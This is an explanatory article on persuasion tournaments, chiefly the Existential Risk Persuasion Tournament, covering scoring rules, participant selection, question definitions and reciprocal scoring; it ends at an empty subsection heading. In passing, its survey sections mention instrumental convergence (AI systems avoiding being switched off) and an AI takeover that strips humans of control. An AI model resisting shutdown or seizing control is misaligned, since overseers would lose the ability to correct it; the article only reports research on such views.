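# Persuasion tournaments and adversarial collaboration between forecasters and AI experts

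## What a persuasion tournament is and where the idea came from

A persuasion tournament is a forecasting contest in which participants estimate the probabilities of future events, argue about them in teams and then forecast again. The organizers reward both accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. The best-known case is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it brought together 80 superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 89 experts on dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They argued about how likely those dangers are to kill much or all of humanity by 2100. The two groups ended far apart, especially on AI. Across all causes, the median expert gave human extinction a 6% chance and the median superforecaster 1%, according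 to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the XPT, which combined the traditions of the modern forecasting tournament and adversarial collaboration. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, FRI's chief scientist, helped create the first, and *About FRI* describes the institute's work as building on his. Daniel Kahneman named the second, in which scientists who disagree run a study together.

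### Putting a score on a probability

A probability forecast is a number from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%) expressing how likely a forecaster thinks an event is. Words are too vague for this. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) note in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90% depending on context, and nobody can prove a forecaster wrong if they only ever say "might".

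To speak for a group, organizers usually take the group median, the forecast in the middle when one lines them all up by size. If five people say 1%, 1%, 2%, 6% and 60%, the median is 2% and the mean is 14%, so one very worried (or very careless) person barely shifts the median. It also hides that person, which is worth remembering whenever a median stands in for "what experts think". Medians do tend to be accurate. When FRI later scored the XPT questions that had resolved, the median forecast beat individual participants by roughly one standard deviation, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

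The usual grade for a forecast is the Brier score. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where people had quarrelled for half a century over how to grade weather forecasts, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, offered a scale. For a yes/no event it comes down to this:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25. (Some authors double the formula, so that it runs from 0 to 2.)

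Squaring the difference between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p, so reporting p gives the best expected score. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Some sensible-looking formulas lack it. If organizers used the plain distance between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed 70% would do best to report 100%, because the expected penalty would be 0.30, compared with 0.42 for reporting 70%.

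### From expert judgment to superforecasters

Tetlock first applied scores like these to professionals in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which drew on about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on matters such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war between countries. The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. But the study was a weak test of how good people can get, as Tetlock and colleagues later admitted. Tetlock had promised the wary professionals anonymity to win their cooperation, so nobody could publicly win or lose.

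In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, set five university-based groups to compete for the most accurate geopolitical forecasts, as Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) recount in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. Each group could recruit its own forecasters and combine their answers as it liked. Tetlock (2015) recalled in *Edge Master Class 2015* that the agency thought it ambitious to beat the crowd's simple average by 20% in the first year and by 50% in the fourth. Over the first two years the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led, beat the average of its own control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. The project credited roughly 10% each to recruiting better forecasters, training them against cognitive biases, and having them work in teams or markets instead of alone, and another 35% to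 better statistics for combining the forecasts.

The superforecasters come from this project, which each year put the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams. Experts the project consulted disagreed about whether this was wise, and some warned that the top 2% had just been lucky and would fall back toward the average. Mellers and colleagues (2015) found in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* that they did not fall back, two years in a row. In the second year, their averaged forecasts beat the target that IARPA had set for the fourth.

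That record comes from questions about events months to a year ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, and IARPA picked questions about events that its question writers gave a 10% to 90% chance of happening. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers wrote in 2022 that no one had tested whether superforecasting methods could cope with very rare events, and that there were sound statistical reasons to expect their benefit to shrink toward zero as events get rarer. This concession carries weight because it comes from the program's own founders and colleagues. Extinction by 2100 is distant and, on most views, improbable, so the XPT's superforecasters had earned their excellent records on a different kind of question.

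### Adversarial collaboration

Kahneman, a psychologist and Nobel laureate, disliked the way scientists usually argue, with a critique, a reply and a rejoinder. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, he calls this "angry science", in which critics attack the other side's weakest argument and hardly anyone concedes anything. In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents instead agree on a test and carry it out together, often with a neutral arbiter.

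The model case concerned a well-known puzzle about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a passion for social justice. People who read about her tend to rate "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", which it cannot be. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig thought the error would disappear if researchers asked how many of 100 such people fit each description and worded the "and" less ambiguously. Kahneman thought it would persist under one of Hertwig's wordings. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes the three experiments that followed, with Mellers as arbiter. In the first, the error persisted under the disputed wording. In the second, run without filler items at Hertwig's suggestion, it disappeared. Kahneman then proposed a third with several filler items, and the error returned.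 He and Hertwig interpreted the results differently and still disagreed afterward.

They still counted the exercise a success because, in their view, a good collaboration only has to produce surprising results, insightful discussion and testable hypotheses. Under their protocol, each side names in advance the results that would change its mind, at least somewhat, and the arbiter records these predictions and keeps control of the data. Both sides also accept beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose another. The method was older than they had thought. Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had published a similar collaboration in 1988, and Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman apologized to them in an *Erratum* four months after their own 2001 paper.

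Kahneman did not expect the method to change people's minds. In an earlier series of experiments, he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, each agreed beforehand that a given result would count against their own theory, but on seeing that result, each found a reason why it did not. Kahneman jokes that an unwelcome finding adds 15 points to a scientist's IQ. On this view, the method helps because an adversary pushes for experiments that could count against a researcher's theory, while researchers left to themselves pick ones that are likely to favour it.

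Tetlock and colleagues proposed combining the two traditions in 2014, with rival camps making "reputational bets" on outcomes before anyone knew the results. They were more hopeful than Kahneman and suspected that public scores would make people's claims more careful and bring the camps together faster once the evidence began to favour one side.

That hope depends on evidence becoming available. Tetlock had already tried an adversarial collaboration with Nassim Taleb, a writer on extreme events, on whether it is worth estimating the probabilities of rare disasters, but they never finished their joint paper. Tetlock and colleagues attribute this partly to the sceptics' argument that it could take centuries to find out whose estimates were any good.

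### What an ordinary tournament cannot score

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed a new kind of tournament to address this difficulty. They first posted the proposal in January 2022, five months before the XPT opened. They argued that the stakes in existential risk are extreme and feedback is slow. The questions that matter most to policy may take decades to resolve, by which time the answers may be useless. Good proxies are also hard to find, because there are no past human extinctions on which to test forecasters and nobody knows for certain which short-term events foreshadow one.

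Waiting until 2100 would hardly settle the matter either. If humanity goes extinct, no one will be left to score the forecasts. If it survives, a forecaster who gave extinction a 6% chance scores 0.0036, and one who gave it 1% scores 0.0001. Survival is only about 1.05 times as likely under the 1% forecast as under the 6% forecast, so it would be very weak evidence for the lower number.

The Brier score also barely distinguishes between small probabilities when a rare event happens. If one forecaster gave the event a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%, they score 0.980 and 0.998, although the second thought it ten times less likely. Karger and colleagues therefore favoured the logarithmic rule, which is also proper. It takes the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what occurred, so the two would score −4.6 and −6.9, and anyone who had said 0% would score minus infinity.

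They also considered the objection that scoring should penalize underestimates of extinction risk more heavily than proper scoring rules do, because underestimating the risk is much worse than overestimating it. They answered that lopsided scoring would confuse forecasters and damage the credibility of the results, and that policymakers can add their own caution afterwards. This seems right, because a reader who can't tell whether a number already includes a safety margin can't do much with it.

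Alongside accuracy on short-run questions, they proposed to measure four things that do not require waiting for the distant event:

- Intersubjective accuracy, meaning how well forecasters predict one another's forecasts, which organizers can check within days and reward through a method called reciprocal scoring.
- The quality of the questions that participants suggest.
- The quality of their explanations.
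- Their judgment of which policies would reduce a risk, and by how much.

Under the proposal, a good question is one where forecasts would differ depending on the answer. In a made-up example, forecasters give a 45% chance of global economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 if AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030, and a 10% chance if it does not. If the question is instead whether the Red Sox win the World Series, the forecast is 15% either way. The proposal compares questions using a measure called the evidence ratio, which is the gap between the average forecasts under the two answers, divided by the typical spread among forecasters under a given answer.

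For explanations, they described a "Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament", in which each team tries to move the other team's forecasts in the right direction. Writers are scored by how much they improve the reader's Brier score, so an eloquent but misleading writer loses points. If an explanation moves a reader from 30% to 50% and the event then happens, the reader's Brier score falls from 0.49 to 0.25 and the writer earns 0.24 points. If the event doesn't happen, the reader's score worsens from 0.09 to 0.25 and the writer loses 0.16 points.

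This formula needs a known outcome. On a question about 2100, an organizer can see that a reader changed their mind but not whether the change was an improvement. The organizer has to use predictions of other people's forecasts instead, and the authors admitted that teams may agree with each other because they share a misconception. They also admitted that no one yet knew how fast the links between early indicators and long-run outcomes would weaken. In 2022 the case for the design rested on argument, with very little evidence yet from questions that take this long to resolve. The XPT was a chance to get some. Its results appeared in a journal as *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), whose subtitle keeps the name by calling it a "hybrid persuasion-forecasting tournament".

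### How it differs from other methods, and the order of work

A one-off survey such as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) can record what AI experts believe and why, but the experts never have to answer one another. A prediction market pays traders when an event resolves, so it gives them little incentive to trade on a question about 2100. Karger and colleagues add that markets tend to do worse than scored polls on questions that run for months or years. A Delphi panel is the closest to a persuasion tournament because its members give independent judgments and reasons before they confer, but organizers usually run one to reach a consensus. A persuasion tournament has people with different kinds of expertise argue against each other and rewards those who persuade the other side.

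An organizer's work goes roughly in this order:

1. Choose the participants, and write questions that someone can later resolve without a quarrel.
2. Decide how to reward forecasts on questions that will not resolve in time.
3. Run the discussion in stages. In the XPT people forecast alone, then met others of their own kind, then joined merged groups of superforecasters and experts before forecasting again, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes.
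4. Compare the first forecasts with the last, to see whether anyone moved.
5. If a gap remains, bring a few people from each side into a smaller adversarial collaboration to find out why.
6. Look for near-term questions whose answers would change their minds.
7. Score the forecasts as events come in, and compare them with what later panels say.
8. Decide how to use the numbers if the groups still disagree.

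## Choosing the participants and writing the questions

Some of the gap between experts and superforecasters in the XPT may come from FRI's choices about whom to accept as an expert and exactly what to ask.

### Who took part in the XPT

To find experts, FRI contacted organizations that work on existential risk, university departments, and research labs in universities and companies. It also advertised on blogs and Twitter. Applicants had to have studied existential risk, formally or informally, and have at least three hours a week free for 12 to 16 weeks. FRI offered participants $2,000 to $10,000, depending on their participation and accuracy. Hundreds of people applied, and two independent analysts sorted them by publications and work history. A third rater settled disagreements after a group discussion.

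FRI ended up with 80 experts: 32 on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate, and 15 "general" experts who study long-run risks to humanity. They included think-tank staff, graduate students in synthetic biology, and well-published researchers at leading AI labs. There were few specialists on any one danger. For example, the "domain expert" forecast for human extinction from AI by 2100 is the median of 29 people's forecasts, according to a post Hadshar wrote with FRI about the AI results.

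The XPT had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts overall, as Morris (2023) reports in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. FRI's results page and Hadshar's post reverse the two numbers. The XPT paper puts the expert sample at 80, and its counts for the five fields add up to that number. Hadshar's own table also has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, which would be impossible if only 80 took part.

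Experts were hard to recruit, and a reported 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. One participant who found parts of the tournament a drag said they stayed to the end because they had promised to, because they believed in forecasting, and for the money. Expert numbers kept falling after the tournament. In a follow-up survey, only 21 AI experts gave a forecast for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 78 superforecasters.

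### Whether the volunteers were typical

Critics suspect that the gap partly reflects who agreed to participate. People who already believe that AI may kill everyone have more reason to spend months forecasting it than people who find the idea silly. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated extinction risk as a priority. About 44% of the experts also reported spending over 200 hours in the previous year on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

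A second objection is that the experts who joined may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that humanity could end this century. Superforecasters already spend their spare time on forecasting contests, but joining one was unusual for a working scientist, and the dropout rate suggests that many had second thoughts. One reader who made this argument proposed testing it by recruiting equally busy academics from unrelated fields, a group the XPT did not have. If they also gave high estimates, the experts' estimates might owe more to personality than to knowledge.

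FRI conceded in the XPT paper that its volunteers do not represent the experts in each field. Its best reply is that the experts did not simply give higher probabilities for every risk. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, pointed out in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that experts and superforecasters gave nearly identical forecasts, about 0.004%, for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids. He also noted that the experts' overall extinction forecast was roughly in line with earlier expert estimates.

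The asteroid result is evidence against general alarmism, but it is little evidence about selection for concern about AI, because a person's view of the danger may well have influenced their choice of career. The agreement with earlier estimates is even weaker evidence, because those surveys also depended on who chose to answer. Selection probably raised the experts' median, but the XPT alone can't show by how much.

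No organizer could entirely remove this kind of selection, because people who find the case for AI risk convincing are more likely to spend years studying it. A panel that knows the arguments well will therefore lean towards people who accept them, even if everyone invited takes part.

Some participants also had doubts about the other group. One believed that FRI had counted them as a superforecaster without the record to justify it. Others remembered answers that could not be right, such as a higher chance that something would happen by 2030 than by 2050, or a total of fewer than 100 future humans. These recollections are anonymous, and a few careless answers barely change a median. Still, the case for taking superforecasters seriously depends on their past scores, so an organizer should be able to say where each person's record comes from.

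### Which experts count

The risk of extinction from AI spans several fields, so even a panel that perfectly represents one of them leaves out relevant expertise. A forecaster has to judge whether very capable AI will arrive, whether it would threaten people, and whether people could stop it. Some of the XPT's readers argued that whether people could stop it is largely a question about conflict and weapons, on which a software researcher has no special authority. Others replied that outsiders can estimate how often geopolitical events happen from many past cases, but that AI offers few such cases. On that view, technical knowledge should matter more here than in the tournaments where superforecasters earned their reputations.

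AI researchers also differ in how well they know the arguments about AI risk. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. Respondents rated how well they knew several ideas and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of AI systems with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of it.

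People who knew these ideas better tended to be more worried. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated negatively (−0.23) with the view that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Among those who were at least fairly familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

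Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, which may be true, but the evidence is weak. A correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers, and people may read about AI safety because they are already worried. About 9% of the respondents were AI safety researchers, who know the ideas and are far more concerned than the others, so they alone could account for some of the correlation. Most of these researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

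In a small experiment within the survey, respondents read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and their opinions barely changed. This counts against the explanation, but it does not refute Field's suggestion, because the reading took only a few minutes. The survey's response rate was about 10%, so, as Field acknowledges, its sample has the same self-selection problem as the XPT.

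A bigger concern for an organizer is that Field's experts fell into two clusters, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. When opinion splits like this, changing a few panel members can move the median a long way. If 16 of 31 experts say 1% and 15 say 10%, the median is 1%, but replacing one person from the first group with one from the second makes it 10%. Real opinions are more spread out, but the choice between recruiting, say, lab engineers and safety researchers can still have a large effect on the median.

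### Representing a field or picking opponents

Researchers who want to know why people disagree need participants who disagree, and it hardly matters how common those participants' opinions are. A survey of what a field believes, by contrast, needs a random sample from a list of the field's members and a good response rate.

For its 2023 adversarial collaboration, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) picked 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics because they disagreed strongly about the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group put the risk at 25%, and the skeptics put it at 0.1%. Because FRI chose the participants for their views, the 25% figure doesn't represent the opinion of AI experts in general.

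The XPT is harder to classify. FRI chose its experts for their credentials, not their opinions, but they were volunteers rather than a random sample. Such a group is good enough for learning whether arguments change informed people's minds, but less good for estimating what a profession thinks, which is how people often use the forecasts. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, for example, Matt Clancy treats the XPT forecasts as the gold standard for the risk of biological catastrophe, though he warns that they are not necessarily correct. FRI has since set up LEAP, a separate panel that surveys AI experts repeatedly.

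### What the forecasters had to answer

FRI spent about six months on definitions. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that earlier writers had used "risk from AI" for anything from people being annoyed by it to human extinction, which made their estimates impossible to compare. FRI wanted everyone to start from the same definition of each outcome, which could run to three pages.

The questions covered two main outcomes for each major danger. A catastrophe meant that the danger killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant that it reduced the human population below 5,000, so a few thousand people could survive and it would still count. Forecasters gave a probability for each outcome by 2030, 2050 and 2100. These probabilities are cumulative, so the 2050 figure includes the chance that the outcome happens by 2030.

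Everyone had to answer the questions about existential risk. Each participant also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions and could choose to answer more. One asked how much would be spent on computing for the largest AI experiment by 2024. Another asked when AI would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers. For the bestseller question, FRI specified that the AI had to do most of the writing with minimal human input, and that a panel could decide if the facts were unclear. Without such a rule, forecasters could spend weeks arguing about AI when they really disagreed about what "written by" means.

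FRI asked about engineered and natural pathogens only in the survey after the main tournament, because its funders worried about information hazards, in this case that a detailed discussion of engineered diseases might help somebody make one. Most participants responded to the survey, but their pathogen forecasts did not go through the team discussions, so they are not quite comparable with the forecasts on AI or nuclear war.

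Clancy counts 59 questions in the tournament, while other accounts give 172. The larger figure most likely comes from counting each date or part of a question separately. For instance, human extinction caused by AI by 2030, 2050 and 2100 would be one question in the first count and three in the second. If all 59 questions had three parts, the total would be 177, which is close to 172.

### Why mix short questions with long ones

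The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) included short-run questions partly because it could score them within a few years. If the most accurate participants had given similar answers about extinction, that would have been a reason to trust those answers. But FRI found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

FRI also hoped that the short-run questions would give early evidence of which group was right about the long run. They did not do this very well. Morris reports that the two groups agreed on many of them, so the answers could not help settle the disagreement about 2100.

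Asking so many questions had drawbacks. Karger calls it a flaw of the project that FRI did not collect enough early forecasts on the short-run questions to see whether the groups converged on them. One superforecaster complained afterwards that the organizers had spread the persuasion over too many questions, and would have dropped most of the 59 to concentrate on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human-level to far beyond it. That seems a fair criticism, since four months at a few hours a week is hardly enough time both to cover many risks and to debate one of them thoroughly.

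### How a definition moves the answer

The XPT's thresholds for catastrophe and extinction are far apart. With a world population of about 8 billion, a catastrophe requires about 800 million deaths, while extinction requires all but 5,000 people to die, which is 99.99994% of humanity. An AI disaster that killed 90% of people would count only as a catastrophe. In a comment on Morris, the reader Vasco Grilo suggested asking about thresholds in between. Grilo guessed that many people who forecast "extinction" were imagining losses of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million people alive.

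The choice of outcome also changes how far apart the groups look. For all causes together, the experts' forecast of extinction by 2100 was six times the superforecasters', while their forecast of catastrophe was about twice as high (20% against 9%). In percentage points, however, the gap was larger for catastrophe (11 points) than for extinction (5 points). Summaries that compare the size of these disagreements therefore need to specify the measure used.

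Small changes in a condition can also affect forecasts. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that very advanced AI had arrived by 2070, and described it in two ways. One was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or that transformed the world as profoundly as such AI would. The other was transformative AI, meaning that the world economy in some year was more than 15% larger than in any previous year. Hadshar reports that the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 6% under the first description and 3% under the second. The superforecasters gave 1% both times. Only 23 experts answered, so the exact ratio means little, but their forecasts still differed considerably between two descriptions that people often treat as interchangeable.

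Differences in definitions and deadlines also make the XPT's figures hard to compare with other people's estimates. The philosopher Toby Ord put existential catastrophe from AI at 10% in *The Precipice*, and readers often compare that with the XPT's figures. But Ord was estimating the chance that AI destroys humanity's long-term potential, which can happen without extinction, and his deadline was 2120.

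The main dispute over FRI's 2023 study was about outcomes that people survive. The study's definition of "existential catastrophe" required either extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. Critics objected that an AI takeover might not count if it left people alive and reasonably well off, even though humans would have permanently lost control of their future. That loss of control is one of the central fears of many people who worry about AI. If it didn't count, concerned participants who expected such a takeover would have had to leave it out of their forecasts, and skeptics' low forecasts would not have shown how likely they thought it was.

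FRI included a check question with an easier threshold, which was AI killing more than 60% of humanity. The concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%, compared with 25% and 0.1% on the main question. The gap narrowed from 250-fold to 32-fold, though it widened in percentage points. This shows that the disagreement did not depend on the demanding phrase about a million years. It does not fully answer the critics, because the check question also excludes a takeover in which most people survive.

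The two sides were much closer on a broader question. According to Karger, FRI also asked about a cluster of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, which included extinction and cases where AI at least halved the population and greatly reduced human wellbeing. The concerned group gave this a 40% chance and the skeptics 30%. Karger concluded that the two sides disagree a good deal about timing. That is plausible, but FRI changed both the outcome and the deadline. Finding out how much of the skeptics' jump from 0.1% to 30% came from the extra nine centuries would require asking about the same cluster by 2100 as well.

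### Probabilities below 1%

Even a clear question may get an unreliable answer if the true probability is tiny. Karger says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". In the XPT, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. Few people have experience that would help them tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance.

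Morris describes two opposite errors. People usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but when asked to think about them carefully, they tend to give them too much weight. Tournament participants think about extinction for months, so the second error is the more obvious worry, though a forecaster who dismissed the whole subject could still make the first.

FRI's most striking evidence on answer formats comes from surveys of the public. Among 912 college graduates, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, FRI showed people from the same sample examples of low-probability events and then asked for the answer as odds, in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

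People probably had no precise opinion about extinction and took a number from the scale in front of them, since their actual opinions are unlikely to have changed by that much. Percentages make people think of numbers from 1 to 99, while odds remind them of rare events like winning the lottery or being struck by lightning. But FRI changed both the format and the examples, so this comparison can't show which one caused the difference. A better experiment would have four groups, two asked for percentages and two for odds, with only one group in each pair shown the examples.

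An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably smaller for experts and superforecasters, because most experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is reasonable, but even a much smaller effect would be a serious problem. If a new format lowered the AI experts' 3% only a hundredfold, it would become 0.03%, well below the superforecasters' 0.38%.

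Background material can also anchor forecasts. The XPT's AI question listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. One reader suspected this had drawn the experts towards 5%. One participant thought the list had made people reluctant to go above the 10% or so given by the best-known people worried about AI. The superforecasters saw the same list and gave far lower final forecasts, so anchoring can't explain the gap unless it affected the experts much more. An organizer could test for anchoring by giving the list to a random half of the participants.

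Organizers can also check forecasts for consistency by adding them up. The superforecasters' median forecasts for extinction by 2100 were 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear war, 0.012% for pathogens and 0.0043% for causes outside human control. These sum to about 0.47%, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. This doesn't prove that any forecaster was inconsistent, because medians need not add up and the 1% also covers dangers that nobody listed. But an organizer should show each forecaster this sort of difference so they can explain or correct it.

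Some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, policymakers should treat the smaller forecast as if it were the larger one. Stan Pinsent, commenting on Morris, replied that the errors are probably mostly overestimates, because people hardly ever think about events as unlikely as 0.000001% and so say 0.001% when they mean "almost never". If so, the very low forecasts in the XPT would be too high more often than too low. But nobody has shown that this is true of extinction forecasts, and even if it were, we wouldn't know whether the experts' 3% is too high.

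In 2023 FRI planned to test how well people handle such numbers by checking whether skilled forecasters contradict themselves and by having them forecast events in simulated worlds where researchers know the true probability. It was also experimenting with asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. Pinsent suggested asking first for the order of magnitude, for example between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a number. These methods may make answers more consistent without making them more accurate.

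### Checks for an organizer

1. Decide whether the panel should represent a field or contain opponents, and state this next to every median.
2. Publish how many people you invited, how many accepted and how many dropped out, separately for each group.
3. Before the first forecast, record participants' fields, previous work on the risk and links to movements that have a position on it.
4. Ask a few colleagues to apply each definition to awkward cases, such as an AI takeover that kills nobody.
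5. Include at least one outcome between "many people die" and "everyone dies", and keep the deadline the same when you change the outcome.
6. Have the software question any forecast that falls as the deadline gets later, or a total that is smaller than one of its parts.
7. For risks below 1%, give random halves of each group different answer formats, and report both results.
8. Cut the list of questions until participants have time to argue about every one that remains.

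## Rewarding forecasts on questions that will not resolve in time

Forecasters need a reason to answer carefully, and ordinary tournaments give them one by scoring their forecasts, often with prize money attached. But as Ezra Karger said in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, it is very hard to get people to care about winning $10 for being accurate about 2100. At 5% interest, $10 paid in 2100 was worth about 22 cents when the XPT ran in 2022, and most of the participants will not live to collect it.

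A bigger prize would not help with forecasts of extinction, because nobody could collect the money afterwards. Suppose an organizer promises to pay $100 × (1 − Brier score) in 2100, and a forecaster believes the probability of extinction is p but reports q. If humanity survives, the forecaster receives 100(1 − q²) dollars. If it doesn't, they receive nothing. The expected payment is therefore 100(1 − p)(1 − q²) dollars, which is highest when q is zero for any p below 1, even though the Brier score normally rewards honest forecasts.

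Organizers therefore reward forecasters based on something they can observe sooner, such as what other forecasters say today, what happens in the next few years, or what a panel later concludes. Each of these replaces the original question with another one, and readers may mistake a good answer to the replacement for an answer to the original.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed splitting skilled forecasters into separate teams and paying each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. The penalty is the squared distance between the two:

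Penalty = (report − reference group's median)²

The organizer can work this out as soon as both teams have answered, even if the question is about 2100 or a policy that no government will adopt.

The idea goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared investing to a newspaper beauty contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick, so they have no reason to choose the faces they like best. Reciprocal scoring is meant to avoid this problem by using good forecasters who know that the others are good too. If they are, their best guess about what the others will say is also their best guess about the truth.

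Scott Alexander (2021), in *Mantic Monday 11/15*, explains this with the idea of a Schelling point, an answer people settle on when they must coordinate without talking. Two friends who must meet in a city but can't arrange a place beforehand will each go somewhere the other is likely to think of. Forecasters on separate teams could in principle coordinate on any number, but both teams can work out an accurate estimate independently.

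The argument fails for a forecaster who thinks the reference group is wrong. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 3% chance of extinction from AI but expects the group's median to be 0.5%. Reporting 3% brings an expected penalty of (0.03 − 0.005)² = 0.000625, while reporting 0.5% brings none, so 0.5% is the best report. The forecaster's own belief affects the best report only to the extent that it helps them predict the median. If they are unsure about the median, the best report is its expected value. With an 80% chance that the median is 0.5% and a 20% chance that it is 3%, that is 1%.

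Reciprocal scoring also shares the Brier score's weakness of barely penalizing large relative errors in small probabilities. If the median is 0.1%, someone who reports 1% is off by a factor of ten but receives a penalty of only 0.000081. Someone who reports 60% when the median is 50% receives a penalty of 0.01, over 120 times as large. If the organizer deducts $100 times the penalty, the first mistake costs less than a cent and the second costs a dollar, so forecasters have almost no financial reason to research small probabilities carefully.

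An organizer could instead square the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and the median, so that reporting 1% against a median of 0.1% costs as much as reporting 10% against 1%. (The organizer would have to ban forecasts of 0%, because their penalty would be infinite.) But this gives the forecaster who believes 3% a much stronger reason to hide that opinion. Reporting it honestly loses them only about six cents of the $100 under the ordinary rule, but a substantial part of the payment under the logarithmic rule.

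### Testing it on questions with known answers

Karger and colleagues first tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers they could check. In early June 2021 they asked people on Prolific, a website for recruiting survey participants, to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures, oil prices and the stock market. After excluding people who failed attention checks, rushed or gave impossible answers, they had 1,284 participants, whom they had randomly assigned to three groups:

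- 423 people heard that the five whose forecasts were closest to the real outcomes would each win $100.
- 428 people heard that the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters would each win $100.
- 433 people, the control group, heard that five of them would win $100 in a random draw.

Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions and competed for a prize based on real outcomes.

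The researchers measured each person's squared error relative to the control group's, so lower numbers mean better forecasts. The median was −0.53 for people scored on outcomes, −0.52 for people under reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the control group. The first two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.40), and both did better than the control group. The superforecasters did best, at −0.87. People under reciprocal scoring also worked about as hard as those scored on outcomes, spending a median of 44 minutes on the survey compared with 41, while the control group spent 37.

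On a second measure, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring on outcomes (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03). This measure used five numbers that participants gave for each question, ranging from a value they thought the outcome had a 5% chance of falling below to one it had a 95% chance of falling below. The researchers added up the squared distance of each number from the outcome, which penalizes people for expressing uncertainty. In the paper's example, someone forecasts a temperature as 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and it turns out to be 75. Their total is 1,125, but it would have been 125 if they had written 80 five times. The difference between the groups may therefore reflect the width of their ranges rather than the quality of their forecasts.

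The main result is good evidence that predicting experts' forecasts can motivate people as well as predicting events does. It is weaker evidence for the full scheme, in which two groups predict each other's forecasts. The superforecasters on the reference panel were predicting real outcomes, so there was no danger of everyone settling on an arbitrary number. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) makes this point and calls the setup much closer to "proxy" scoring, where the organizer uses a good estimate in place of the unknown truth. The participants also had little reason to think that the superforecasters would be badly wrong about the price of oil in three weeks, whereas many experts think superforecasters are badly wrong about AI extinction.

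### Testing it on questions without known answers

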